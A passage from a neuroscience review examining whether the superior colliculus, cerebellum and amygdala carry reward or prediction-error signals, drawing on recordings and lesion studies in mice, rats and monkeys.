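Reward can also affect the upper layers even when it carries no information about the next image. Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder (2023), in *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice*, found that a drop of water on one trial changed the response to the next image in about 20 per cent of visually responsive neurons, usually by increasing it. Licking and changes in pupil size did not account for the effect. It could be a general boost to vision after success rather than an estimate of the image's value.

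### Looming shadows

Some events affect the colliculus without any training. A dark disc expanding overhead resembles a diving bird to a mouse, and an approaching shape is evidently more alarming from above than from the side. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice ran to a shelter on 42 of 56 trials when the disc expanded overhead, typically within half a second. When it expanded on a screen to one side, they fled on only 36 of 68 trials and took about 1.8 seconds.

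The part of the colliculus nearest the midline responds to these discs, and *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* describes how its activity grows with the salience of the threat. This part of the colliculus excites neurons in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that controls defensive reactions. If the excitation reaches a threshold, the mouse runs. The sorting of threats may begin earlier, in the retina, since *Specific retinal neurons regulate context-dependent defensive responses to visual threat* links particular types of cell there to the choice between freezing and fleeing.

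Mice can learn to ignore the disc, even though their reaction to it is innate. Activity in the colliculus falls when the disc appears repeatedly, but researchers have not established whether this is how the mice learn. The "salience of the threat" is ambiguous. Experimenters often vary it by changing the disc's contrast with the background, so a neuron that responded only to contrast would look like a threat detector. If the signal triggers escape but does not change what the mouse does later, it starts a reflex and is not a negative reward.

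### Faces

Human newborns turn towards face-like patterns immediately after birth, when most of their visual cortex is still immature. The review *Fast Detector/First Responder* describes the theory that an inborn system below the cortex draws their gaze to faces, and that cortical areas gradually learn to recognise them. The colliculus is the obvious candidate for this system because it receives fibres directly from the retina.

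Recordings from monkeys seemed to support this. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found 216 neurons in the upper layers that responded to their images. The fastest responses were to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and blurring the images made no difference. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, argued that the monkey colliculus contains a template for faces and may serve as an innate detector. However, recordings from the colliculus cannot show which route the information took to get there.

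Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) tested the route in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, published in *Neuron* in 2024. They showed two adult monkeys 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. The five groups matched in contrast, size and fineness of detail, so differences in these features could not explain a preference for faces. About 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, roughly half of the 222 neurons responded differently to the different groups, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. A computer program could use the neurons' activity at that moment to tell faces from other pictures with 80 per cent accuracy. The specialised face areas of the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds.

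The researchers then injected muscimol into the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay in the thalamus through which signals from the retina reach the visual cortex. This left the direct fibres from the retina to the colliculus intact. If those fibres carried the information about faces, the early preference should have survived. Instead, the neurons almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. Primates have no known pathway from the relay straight to the colliculus, so the signals most likely pass through the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive them.

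The same laboratory has now ruled out several other explanations. In a preprint, *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026), muscimol in the relay reduced visual responses in the colliculus by 98 per cent, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. The bursts that accompany saccades were mostly unchanged, so the neurons could still fire. Visual responses were also lost in the uppermost layers, where the fibres from the retina end. Muscimol in the primary visual cortex also weakened the responses.

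These results count strongly against a detector in adult monkeys that works directly from the retina. They don't show that the preference for faces is learned, because the visual cortex could have some of the necessary wiring at birth. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of the primary visual cortex from filters that respond to edges and stripes, and a program used the filters' output to separate faces from other pictures correctly about 80 per cent of the time. But they had to train the program, so the model doesn't show whether a monkey's brain acquires the equivalent connections through experience.

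Vlad Ayzenberg of Temple University told The Transmitter, in *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, that a study of newborn monkeys would settle the debate. Direct fibres from the retina might matter more in the first weeks of life than later. For now, the behaviour of human newborns is better evidence of an innate preference for faces than any recording from the colliculus.

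Katz and colleagues also tested looming patterns, and the monkeys' responses to them vanished. Most of the retina's output cells send fibres to the colliculus in mice, but only about 5 to 10 per cent do in primates. A circuit that detects looming shadows in a mouse may therefore work differently in a monkey or a person.

### Detector, priority map or store of value

The best evidence that the colliculus detects innately important events comes from looming in mice. In Byrnes's theory, the colliculus supplies visual information to the steering subsystem, so a crude detector there could signal to an innate reward function that a predator or a parent is nearby before the animal has learned anything about either. In adult monkeys, the colliculus distinguishes faces quickly but depends on the cortex to do so, which makes it harder to separate from the parts of the brain that learn.

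The neurons that preferred good objects after more than a year seem to store learned value, but the memory could instead lie in the tail of the caudate nucleus and affect the colliculus only when an object appears. Silencing the caudate tail in a trained monkey would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the preference for good objects disappeared while the first visual response remained, the colliculus would not be storing the values by itself.

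A priority map fits the widest range of results, including the whisker experiments. It is also consistent with the response to good objects that no longer earn extra juice, since the monkeys still tended to look at those objects first when free to look anywhere. But "priority" can be defined so loosely that it covers almost anything that makes a neuron fire more. The theory is easier to test if it requires salience, value and attention to merge into a single total. In the conference abstract *Independent encoding of salience, value, and attention in primate superior colliculus*, Murawski (2025) argues instead that the colliculus encodes the three independently.

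None of these experiments provides good evidence of a reward prediction error in the colliculus. The preference for good objects lasts for months without any juice, whereas an error signal should fade as expectations adjust. Omitting an expected reward would be a more direct test.

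## Recordings from the cerebellum

In the classical account of Marr, Albus and Ito, climbing fibres signal only movement errors. If so, they should keep firing at their resting rate when a movement is correct, and neither a cue nor a reward for a correct movement should change that rate.

Researchers usually test this by recording from Purkinje cells. When a climbing fibre fires, it triggers a large, long discharge in its Purkinje cell, called a complex spike. The parallel fibres drive the cell's far more frequent simple spikes. Each complex spike also lets calcium into the cell's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, so calcium imaging of a dendrite shows when its climbing fibre fired.

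In *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (2015), Shogo Ohmae and Javier Medina tested the account in eyeblink conditioning, the kind of learning it explains best. Mice on a treadmill learned that a light came before an air puff. An unexpected puff was more likely to trigger a complex spike than an expected one, even on trials when the mouse had not closed its eye in advance, so a purely supervised error cannot explain the difference. After training, the fibres also fired at the light, and when the light came without a puff, they fired less than at rest. A TD error has all these features, but the fibres' signal has the opposite sign to dopamine's because they fire more when things go worse than expected.

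### Granule cells before a reward

The classical account gives granule cells the job of describing the current movement and sensations. Wagner, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward*, trained mice to push a handle about 8 millimetres for sugar water that came after a short delay. The movement's speed affected 20 per cent of the 561 granule cells, as the classical account would suggest. But the researchers also withheld the sugar water on a random sixth to a quarter of trials, and this revealed three other kinds of cell:

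- 5.5 per cent responded more to the reward than to its omission.
- 12.3 per cent responded more when the reward failed to come.
- 8.9 per cent were active before the reward was due and stopped when it arrived. If it did not arrive, they stayed active for longer.

Licking doesn't seem to explain the three responses. The cells responded in much the same way whether the mouse licked a lot or a little while drinking. The anticipation cells were more active when the mouse licked more before the reward, but early licking is itself a sign that the mouse expects something. They also behaved similarly when the mice had to pull the handle instead of pushing it. In another task, a tone announced the sugar water and the mice didn't have to push. When sugar water came without the tone, the mice drank as usual but the anticipation cells stayed silent, which is hard to explain by licking.

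The activity of the anticipation cells looks more like a value signal than a prediction error, because it continues through the wait for the reward. Wagner and colleagues compare these cells with cells in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex rather than with dopamine neurons. They followed some of the cells over six days of training and found that those with the strongest anticipatory activity at the end had mostly responded after the reward when training began.

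Granule cells get much of their information from the cerebral cortex, so the cerebellum may receive the expectation of reward rather than compute it. A value signal in these cells therefore doesn't show that the cerebellum is a critic.

### Climbing fibres and the news of a reward

William Heffley and Court Hull removed the need for mice to make a correct movement to earn a reward in *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers*. Vertical stripes on a screen turned horizontal for a tenth of a second, and a drop of saccharin followed 0.6 seconds after the change.

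In lobule simplex, a region towards the side of the cerebellum, climbing fibres at first fired after the saccharin. After several days of training they fired after the stripes changed, and 702 of 906 Purkinje cell dendrites no longer responded to the expected saccharin. Unannounced saccharin still made the fibres fire. On average, the response moved 441 milliseconds earlier, while the mice's first lick moved only 185 milliseconds earlier. The response came at nearly the same time whether the mice licked early or late.

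The fibres behaved differently in two neighbouring regions. In Crus II, they came to respond to the stripes but still responded to the expected saccharin, and responded more when it was unannounced. In Crus I, they responded to the stripes even before training and hardly at all to saccharin. Training strengthened their response to the stripes, and they fired to unannounced saccharin only after training. This doesn't fit a TD error, which should be largest for the first drops of saccharin because those should be the most surprising. The fibres in Crus I may instead have signalled a departure from the sequence the mouse had learned.

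When the researchers withheld the saccharin, they found no dip in any of the three regions. (Hull's laboratory has since returned to the question of what these signals teach, in Jin and Hull (2025), *Reward-driven cerebellar climbing fiber activity influences both neural and behavioral learning*.)

Kostadinov, Beau and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive and reactive reward signals conveyed by climbing fiber inputs*, found still more variety within lobule simplex. Their mice turned a small steering wheel to move an object to the middle of a screen and got water half a second after stopping it there. The 1,101 Purkinje cells fell into 32 microzones, strips about 0.17 millimetres wide in which the climbing fibres tend to fire together. Water raised climbing-fibre activity in 16 microzones and lowered it in the other 16, a difference that averaging across the whole region would have largely hidden.

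The more predictable the water was, the smaller the response. Water at random moments produced the largest response, water earned with the wheel a smaller one, and water after a warning tone the smallest. A TD error should follow the same order. If water is worth 1, the error should be nearly 1 when it came at random and nearly 0 after the tone. For earned water it should be about 0.41 (1 − 0.59), because the mice succeeded on 59 per cent of trials and probably could not tell whether they had succeeded, since those that licked early did so equally after good and bad turns. The fibres may have been responding to the click of the valve rather than the water itself, but this matters little to the argument, because the click was the first sign that water had come.

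When a bad turn brought no water, activity rose in some microzones of both kinds. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* reports a similar rise in an earlier experiment from Hull's laboratory, in which mice released a lever for a reward. The review suggests that these fibres signal surprise, whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, and that this signal might encourage an animal to try something new.

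Some climbing-fibre signals reflect movement. In *Cerebellum encodes and influences the initiation, performance, and termination of discontinuous movements*, climbing-fibre input to Purkinje cells increased about a tenth of a second before mice began a bout of licking without an external cue. The same cells did not respond when water failed to come, and the researchers concluded that the activity was probably motor. Ikezoe, Hidaka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cerebellar climbing fibers multiplex movement and reward signals* that a single climbing fibre can carry both movement and reward information.

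### Reward size in monkeys

In *Cerebellar climbing fibers encode expected reward size*, Larry, Yarkoni and colleagues (2019) separated the reward cue, the movement and the reward in time so that they could tell apart the responses to each. A monkey looked at a spot, which changed colour to show whether the reward would be large or small. After a delay, the spot moved and the monkey followed it with its eyes, and then the reward came. The researchers recorded from the flocculus, a part of the cerebellum that helps control eye movements, and from nearby areas.

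Of 220 Purkinje cells, 40 fired complex spikes at different rates after the two colours, and 34 of these fired more after the large-reward colour. Reward size made no difference when the juice arrived. The colour always predicted the reward size correctly, so there was hardly any error to signal at delivery, and the result does not show that the fibres do not signal errors then, as is sometimes concluded. A TD error would also occur at the colour and not at the juice. The experiment did not test whether these fibres respond to a surprising amount, which would have required giving a large reward after the small-reward colour, or the reverse.

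The fibres still signalled movement errors. In 33 cells, complex spikes depended on the direction in which the spot moved, as expected if they signal that the eye is falling behind it. The size of the expected reward did not change this response. Twelve cells responded to both the colour and the direction of movement, so a single fibre can carry information about reward and then, about a second later, about an eye movement.

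How Purkinje cells use the reward information is less clear. During eye movements, simple spikes became less frequent in the directions that produced more complex spikes. This usual pattern fits the idea that climbing fibres weaken parallel-fibre synapses. After the colour change, however, the two kinds of spike were unrelated. Some cells produced more simple spikes for the large reward and others more for the small one. Larry and colleagues suggest that complex spikes may influence simple spikes only when the network is in certain states.

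### Joining reward to supervised learning

A reward error could still teach Purkinje cells if it reached them in the right form. Hoang, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025) explored this possibility in *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning*, using a go/no-go task. Mice got a drink if they licked within a second of the "go" tone, but had to wait an extra 4.5 seconds if they licked after the "no-go" tone. The researchers analysed 6,445 Purkinje cells in Crus II from 17 mice.

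A Q-learning model fitted to each mouse's licking uses the error δ = r − Q, where Q is the reward predicted for an action after a given tone. The reward r is 1 for a lick after the go tone and negative for a lick after the no-go tone. Earlier training had rewarded licks after both tones, so the mice began with some expectation of reward from each. With the average fitted values, the first lick after a no-go tone has r = −0.84 and Q = 0.24, which gives an error of −1.08. The first lick after a go tone has an error of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Both errors shrink towards zero as the mouse learns.

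Hoang and colleagues then statistically separated the climbing-fibre activity into four components that overlapped in the same cells. One was active mainly when mice wrongly licked after the no-go tone. It was strongest early in training, when the error was most negative, and weakened as the error approached zero. Another was active when mice correctly licked after the go tone, and it grew as the positive error shrank. In both components, activity was higher when δ was lower, the inverse relationship that the researchers report.

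A simpler explanation is that, within correct trials and within wrong ones, the fibres might be tracking only how much reward the mouse expects from licking (Q), with no subtraction. On every correct lick r is 1, so δ is 1 − Q, and anything that rises with Q must fall with δ. The same is true of wrong licks, because each mouse's penalty is constant in the model. Varying the size of the drink would separate the two explanations.

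The proposed link with supervised learning is a version of the synaptic rule that Kawato and colleagues derive:

change in w = −η × (C − C₀) × x

As before, w is the synapse's strength, and C and x are the activity of the climbing fibre and the parallel fibre, but C₀ is now the level at which the synapse neither strengthens nor weakens. If climbing-fibre activity is high when the reward error is low, C − C₀ can stand in for −δ, and the rule becomes:

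change in w = η × δ × x

The learning mechanism is still supervised learning, but a reward error now drives it. Hoang and colleagues divide the Purkinje cells into two modules, one for each tone, and give each module its own error. Each module adjusts only the amount of licking after its tone, so a single number is enough to correct it.

They built the scheme into a simulated network of 5,000 neurons. Over 500 trials, licking rose from 3.7 to 4.2 licks per second after the go tone and fell from 2.9 to 1.1 after the no-go tone. But the simulation calculated its errors by comparing the network's licking with the correct response, set at six licks per second for the go tone and none for the no-go tone. They also set a higher C₀ for the go module than for the no-go module. The simulation therefore shows that the rule works when a suitable error is available, but not whether a brain could derive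 that error from reward alone.

The error in the model occurs at the tone, half a second to two seconds before the drink, when the mouse cannot yet compare the drink with its expectation. Hoang and colleagues think that a loop through the cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum predicts the outcome in advance. They place the critic outside Crus II and regard the Purkinje cells in Crus II as actors, because they found no activity at the time of the drink that differed between right and wrong licks as a critic's error should.

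### Reward without drinking

Nearly all these experiments used a drink as the reward. The cerebellum helps to control the tongue and jaw, so the recorded activity could reflect drinking movements rather than reward. *Cerebellar circuits anticipate dopamine rewards*, a 2026 preprint by Filio, Otchere and colleagues from Mark Wagner's laboratory, describes experiments with a reward that an animal can receive without moving. Mice pushed a handle and received brain stimulation one second later. In eight mice, light activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. In 19 others, a wire stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract whose stimulation releases dopamine but also excites other fibres. Mice worked for both kinds of stimulation, typically making 100 or more successful pushes in a session.

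The granule cells behaved much as they had with sugar water. Of 3,464 cells, 22 per cent became steadily more active between the push and the stimulation, and 12 per cent became less active. When the researchers left out the stimulation, the activity lasted longer. Video showed far less jaw movement than in sessions with water, and no new movement replaced it. Preparation for drinking therefore cannot fully explain the anticipatory activity in granule cells.

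Filio and colleagues then retrained nine mice with a wait of two seconds, and the build-up of activity stretched to roughly twice its former length. This happened in 31 per cent of the 340 cells that they could follow through both versions of the task. The stretching is a reason to doubt that the cells signal discounted value, which depends on the time left until the reward, not on when the wait began. If they did signal it, their activity in the last second of a long wait should look the same as their activity over the whole of a short one. Activity that stretches with the wait is more like a timer, showing what fraction of the wait has passed.

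About 66 per cent of 1,048 climbing fibres fired after the stimulation, with a peak at 134 milliseconds, and did not fire when it was omitted. Water produced a weaker response at the same delay, 1.9 spikes per second compared with 4.1 for the stimulation. In a typical session, only about 9 per cent of the fibres responded to the push.

This result could still fit a TD error, although a TD error should have moved from the stimulation to the push during a week of training. Stimulation forces dopamine neurons to fire even when the mouse expects it. If climbing fibres receive information that originates in those neurons, the reward could seem better than expected every time. The push is also not an ideal cue, because the mouse decides when to make it and may already expect the reward before it moves.

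### How well a TD error fits

The table compares the climbing-fibre recordings with three signatures of a TD error. It omits the go/no-go study, whose model treats each trial as a single moment.

| Region and task | Response to whatever predicts the outcome | Larger response to an unexpected outcome | Response to omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeblink area, light and air puff | Yes | Yes | Dip |
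| Lobule simplex, stripes and saccharin | Yes | Yes | No dip |
| Crus I, stripes and saccharin | Yes, but present before training | Yes, but only after training | No dip |
| Crus II, stripes and saccharin | Yes | Yes | No dip |
| Lobule simplex, steering wheel and water | In some microzones | Yes | Rise in some microzones |
| Flocculus and nearby, colour and juice | Yes, mostly for large rewards | Not tested | Not tested |
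| Lobule VI, push and brain stimulation | In few fibres | Not tested | None |

Climbing fibres respond to cues and unexpected outcomes as a prediction error should, but they generally fail to signal the omission of an expected outcome, except when that outcome is an air puff. Their low resting rate makes a dip in activity hard to detect, but this is only a partial explanation, because Kostadinov and colleagues detected a fall in half their microzones when water arrived. A dip at omission might emerge with longer training. *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers* cites recordings in which even dopamine neurons developed one only very late in training.

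Some of the microzones where water lowers activity also became more active when water failed to come, so they responded to water and its absence in opposite directions, like the eyeblink fibres. A reversed reward error would do the same, but it should also dip when the mouse has reason to expect water, and these microzones were the more likely of the two kinds to become active during the wait. Microzones that become active both when water comes and when it fails to come fit unsigned surprise better, so no single formula covers both kinds, even within one lobule.

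This variety is evidence against a single reward error broadcast to every Purkinje cell. But the experiments also used different tasks, species and outcomes, which may explain some of the differences between regions. The comparison of lobule simplex, Crus I and Crus II is the most convincing because the task was the same in all three.

The recordings also don't show where the comparison with expectation takes place. Signals from the face about an air puff reach the inferior olive, where the climbing fibres begin, by a fairly direct route. According to *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, the olive also receives signals from a midbrain area that combines input from the cortex with the cerebellum's own output, and inhibitory fibres from the deep cerebellar nuclei. This inhibition could in principle subtract the cerebellum's learned prediction. Alternatively, the error could be computed elsewhere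 and sent to the olive. Recording the olive's inputs and output during the same task would help to decide between these possibilities.

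## Silencing, driving and damaging the three structures in animals

A neuron can carry a reward signal that the rest of the brain never uses. So researchers have silenced, stimulated or destroyed the amygdala, colliculus and cerebellum to find out whether animals need each of them to learn from reward. The colliculus experiments grew out of a debate about how quickly dopamine neurons respond to light.

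### The problem of speed

Dopamine neurons often begin to respond within 70 to 100 milliseconds of a light coming on. An animal usually needs more than 150 milliseconds to turn its eyes towards the light, so the neurons respond before the animal looks directly at it. In 1999 Peter Redgrave of the University of Sheffield and two colleagues asked whether such a fast response could signal a reward prediction error, since the brain must work out what the light means before it can compare the light with what it expected.

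*Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons* (Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues, 2017) gives the response times. The primary visual cortex first responds after 40 to 60 milliseconds, and the cortical areas that identify objects respond after 80 to 100. Those areas have no obvious direct connection to the dopamine neurons, so their signals would take even longer to get there. The amygdala's value signals, which can take about 200 milliseconds in monkeys, also seem too slow. The colliculus responds within 40 to 50 milliseconds.

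In 2003 researchers injected tracers into the colliculus of rats and found fibres running directly to the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. But under the electron microscope, only 10 of the 80 synapses they could classify were on dopamine neurons. The rest were on other cells nearby, and some of the synapses were probably inhibitory.

The same researchers recorded responses to flashes in the substantia nigra of anaesthetised rats. Removing the visual cortex weakened responses in both the substantia nigra and the colliculus, so this result alone could not show whether those in the substantia nigra came from the cortex or the colliculus. When the researchers treated the colliculus with a drug that blocks inhibition, both responses returned, even without the visual cortex. They then removed the upper layers of the colliculus, and the response in the substantia nigra disappeared.

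In *How visual stimuli activate dopaminergic neurons at short latency* (2005), Dommett, Coizet and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in anaesthetised rats. Blocking inhibition in the colliculus made the neurons respond to light, but doing the same in the visual cortex did not. The researchers concluded that the colliculus's limited ability to analyse stimuli may restrict what the fast dopamine signal can convey. The signal might indicate only that something has happened, not whether it is good for the animal.

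These rats were unconscious, and the flashes predicted nothing. The experiments therefore did not show whether the colliculus could send dopamine neurons a signal about a light that an animal had learned to associate with reward.

### Monkeys with half their visual cortex missing

Takakuwa and colleagues tested this in three monkeys, 6 to 46 months after removing most of the primary visual cortex on one side. Such monkeys see poorly on the opposite side but can still move their eyes to a target there. People with similar damage can do this too, even though they report seeing nothing.

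The monkeys looked at a central point while a red square appeared above or below it. One position predicted a large amount of juice (0.17 millilitres) while the square was visible. The other predicted a small amount (0.06 millilitres) after a delay. After 12 days of training, the two monkeys that were tested licked more in anticipation of the large reward. They did this equally well whether the squares appeared on the damaged or the healthy side of their vision, and they adjusted when the researchers swapped the positions.

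The dopamine neurons' responses were also almost normal. They were stronger for the large-reward square, and they began to differ between the two squares after 122 milliseconds on the damaged side and 112 on the healthy side. The researchers then injected muscimol into the part of the colliculus that represented the large-reward position. Over the next 20 to 30 minutes, one monkey no longer licked in anticipation of the reward, and another licked equally for both squares.

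Five dopamine neurons, recorded before and after the injection, almost stopped responding to the large-reward square. They still responded to the central point, so they had not simply become less active. They also began to fire when the juice arrived, as expected if they signal prediction errors and the square no longer predicted the reward.

So the dopamine response depended on the colliculus when the visual cortex was missing. Takakuwa, Redgrave and Isa (2018), in *Cortical visual processing evokes short-latency reward-predicting cue responses*, tested the healthy side of two of the same monkeys. Muscimol in the colliculus delayed eye movements to the affected position by 53 milliseconds, but anticipatory licking and the average response of nine dopamine neurons to the square did not change significantly.

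The table combines the two experiments.

| Primary visual cortex | Colliculus | Dopamine response to the large-reward square | When it differs from the response to the other square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Working | Strong | 112 or 124 ms, in two samples |
| Removed | Working | Strong | 122 ms |
| Intact | Silenced at that position | Strong | 148 ms |
| Removed | Silenced at that position | Almost gone | No significant difference |

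Either route was enough without the other. But the 2018 experiment could easily have missed a small contribution from the colliculus. The response to the square fell in seven of the nine neurons, and the increase from 124 to 148 milliseconds was in the expected direction but not statistically reliable.

The 2017 result may also have little bearing on healthy monkeys. Katz and colleagues found that in healthy monkeys, the direct fibres from the retina hardly drive the colliculus by themselves. Takakuwa and colleagues' monkeys had at least six months to recover, during which the direct fibres may have taken over work that they don't normally do.

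It is also unclear what the colliculus contributed. In a published review of the 2017 paper by Takakuwa and colleagues, the neuroscientist Ethan Bromberg-Martin pointed out that the two squares differed only in position. The colliculus might have signaled only that something had appeared at the upper left, and another area might have linked that position to its value. Silencing the colliculus could also have disrupted attention to the square. The editors asked the researchers to remove "value coded" from the title because the experiment included no unpleasant outcome and so could not separate value from salience.

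Takakuwa and colleagues replied that there was too little time for a separate area to retrieve the value. They thought that training changes the colliculus's own first response to a cue, so the signal it sends to the dopamine neurons already reflects reward. Bromberg-Martin thought it more likely that other areas, possibly in the cortex, adjust the colliculus from moment to moment.

### A colliculus that learns

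Zhang and colleagues, again including Redgrave, looked for learning in the colliculus itself. They flashed a light at anaesthetised rats and, one second later, stimulated the region containing the dopamine neurons with an electric current. During 60 pairings, a wave of electrical activity in the deep layers of the colliculus, peaking about 76 milliseconds after the flash, grew larger. It shrank again during ten minutes of flashes without the current. In mice, the size of this wave closely matched how many spikes nearby neurons fired.

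The timing of the reward mattered, as it does in conditioning. The wave grew most when the current followed the flash by one second, and less when it followed by two. A current that came three seconds after the flash, or before it, had no comparable effect. The flash and the dopamine signal also had to reach the same side of the brain. When the researchers alternated flashes between the two eyes and stimulated dopamine neurons only on the left, only the left colliculus's response to the right eye grew. (Most fibres from a rat's eye cross to the opposite colliculus.)

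Injecting a drug that blocks D1 dopamine receptors into the deep layers largely prevented the change. The wave grew by about 18 microvolts, compared with 69 after an injection of salt water. An earlier wave, which probably came from the upper layers, still grew. This suggests that the dopamine-dependent learning takes place in the deep layers and is not passed on from the upper ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured dopamine in the striatum of mice. The flash triggered dopamine release only after training. The D1 blocker in the colliculus reduced this release to 24 per cent of normal in three mice, and the activity of dopamine fibres to 31 per cent in four others. The drug barely changed dopamine release in response to the electric current, so it had not disabled the dopamine neurons.

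Zhang and colleagues describe a loop in which dopamine released by a reward strengthens the colliculus's response to a preceding light, and the colliculus then makes dopamine neurons respond to the light alone. Through this loop, the prediction error could move from the reward to the cue without a separate critic. But a TD learner must also subtract the prediction when the reward arrives, and the loop has no step that does this. Stimulating dopamine neurons with an electric current cannot test for such a step, because the current forces them to fire whether or not the reward was predicted.

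Most of the animals were under anaesthesia, but four rats learned while moving freely. The wave grew by a similar amount in these rats, and they began to run when the light flashed. The current was certainly rewarding for them, since they had pressed a lever to receive it.

### Species, task or part of the signal

The sharpest conflict is between the results from Zhang and colleagues' mice and those from the 2018 monkey study. Interfering with the colliculus removed about 70 per cent of the dopamine response to the cue in the mice but made little difference in the monkeys, although both had a working visual cortex.

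The difference between species is the most likely reason, because the colliculus receives a much larger share of the retina's output in mice than in primates. The amount of training could also explain the results, since Zhang and colleagues used 60 pairings, while the monkeys had practised for more than a year. If the colliculus learns quickly and the cortex slowly takes over, the colliculus should matter early in training in both species. Silencing the colliculus in monkeys on their first day with a new cue, and in awake mice after months of practice, would distinguish between the two explanations. Using awake mice would also remove the effect of anaesthesia, which may weaken the cortical route.

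Dopamine neurons can respond to a cue in two stages, first with a fast burst that reflects novelty or salience, then with a later response that reflects value. Zhang and colleagues accept that they may have measured only the fast burst, since their flash was simple and always preceded the reward. If the colliculus normally supplies this burst in monkeys too, silencing it should delay the start of the response but leave the later, value-related stage intact. In the 2018 experiment the response did start later, at 100 milliseconds instead of 85, but the difference was not reliable.

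All these experiments used flashes or positions that the colliculus can easily detect, so the type of cue does not explain the conflict, but it does limit how far the results apply. In the recordings by Griggs and colleagues, collicular neurons distinguished good objects from bad ones too late to start the fast dopamine response. For a cue that an animal has to recognise by its shape, the colliculus could signal that something has appeared, but information about the cue's value probably has to come from elsewhere.

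None of the monkey experiments tested whether learning needs the colliculus, because the monkeys had already learned the cues when the researchers injected muscimol. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this, but they gave the D1 blocker and salt water to the same mice, so the drug may have weakened a response the mice had already learned. The results also don't add evidence of a prediction error to what recordings had suggested, because a response that grows with pairing and fades without it could equally reflect salience or value.

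### Damage to the amygdala

If the amygdala were the brain's only critic, animals without one should learn very poorly from reward. In 2016 Vincent Costa and colleagues tested this by comparing monkeys with damage to the amygdala on both sides with healthy monkeys and with monkeys that had damage to the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The monkeys chose between two pictures, one of which was rewarded more often. Partway through, the better picture became the worse one. In one version, each picture was either always or never rewarded, and in the other the outcomes were uncertain.

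The researchers fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the choices. Monkeys with amygdala damage learned less from rewarded choices and chose less consistently in both versions of the task. Damage to the ventral striatum impaired learning only when the outcomes were uncertain. Monkeys with that damage also made mistakes in the simpler version, but their faster choices accounted for those mistakes.

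Consistency here means how reliably a monkey picks the picture it values more. Models of this kind usually give the probability of choosing A over B as:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the learned values, and β (beta) is the consistency. Suppose that a monkey values picture A at 0.7 and picture B at 0.3. With a β of 5 it chooses A 88 per cent of the time, but with a β of 2.5 and the same learned values it chooses A only 73 per cent of the time. A monkey with a β of 5 that had learned less, and valued the pictures at 0.6 and 0.4, would also choose A 73 per cent of the time. A model can separate poor learning from erratic choice only by tracking how choices change over many trials, so the two deficits that Costa and colleagues report are harder to tell apart than they sound.

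Even so, the deficits fit the recordings of value signals in the amygdala better than those of surprise, because losing a signal of unsigned surprise should slow learning from disappointments as well as from rewards. But the monkeys could still learn, so other structures must also estimate value.

The amygdala may matter more for updating values than for using stable ones. Monkeys can still use stable values while a drug silences the amygdala. In 1997, Ludise Málková and colleagues reported that monkeys with amygdala damage kept choosing objects that hid a food they had just eaten their fill of, while healthy monkeys switched to objects that hid a different food.

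Separate evidence from rats indicates that the amygdala helps surprise speed up learning. In 1993 Peter Holland and Michela Gallagher reported that after damage to the central nucleus, surprising events no longer increased rats' learning about a stimulus, although the rats could still lose interest in a familiar one. This supports the Pearce-Hall interpretation of Roesch and colleagues' recordings, although the recordings came from the basolateral amygdala. The surprise signal may start there and affect learning through the central nucleus, which receives fibres from the basolateral amygdala.

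### From the cerebellum to the dopamine neurons

In 2019 Ilaria Carta, Kamran Khodakhah and colleagues reported that the cerebellum of mice sends excitatory fibres directly to the ventral tegmental area, and that activating these fibres with light was rewarding. The fibres became more active when a mouse explored a chamber containing another mouse. When the researchers silenced the fibres, mice lost their usual preference for that chamber.

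The cerebellum can therefore influence dopamine neurons, which it would have to do if, as Byrnes guesses, it speeds up their signals. But strongly exciting dopamine neurons by almost any route is likely to be rewarding, so the result of stimulating these fibres with light does not show that they normally carry a prediction error. The silencing experiment is better evidence of a natural role, but it tested an existing preference for company, not how mice learn what predicts a reward.

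### Climbing fibres as teachers

Interventions have confirmed much of the classical account of eyeblink conditioning. Activating climbing fibres with light can replace the puff of air, and even slightly weakening their signals can prevent learning.

An error signal must also be able to undo learning when the expected outcome stops coming. Kim, Ohmae and Medina used light to activate the cerebellar neurons that inhibit the inferior olive, the source of the climbing fibres. This alone was enough to make animals lose a learned movement.

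The synaptic rule from Kawato and colleagues explains why. If a climbing fibre normally fires once a second (C₀ = 1) and inhibition silences it (C = 0), then:

change in w = −η × (0 − 1) × x = +η × x

The active parallel-fibre synapses strengthen, which reverses the weakening that produced the movement. The inhibition can therefore act as the negative half of a prediction error, as the dips in the eyeblink recordings suggested. The experiment does not show whether the olive uses the same mechanism for reward, where recordings have mostly shown no dip.

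Jin and Hull tested whether climbing-fibre responses match a prediction error when two cues predict the same reward. They imaged these responses in the lateral cerebellum of mice during Pavlovian training. As in Hull's earlier work, the response moved from the unexpected reward to the cue. Once the fibres no longer responded to the reward, they did not develop a learned response to a second cue that predicted the same reward.

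This resembles blocking, in which a fully predicted reward leaves no error to drive learning about an added cue. If the fibres had come to fire at anything that regularly preceded a reward, they would have responded to both cues. However, a TD error should still move to the added cue if it reliably came before the original one.

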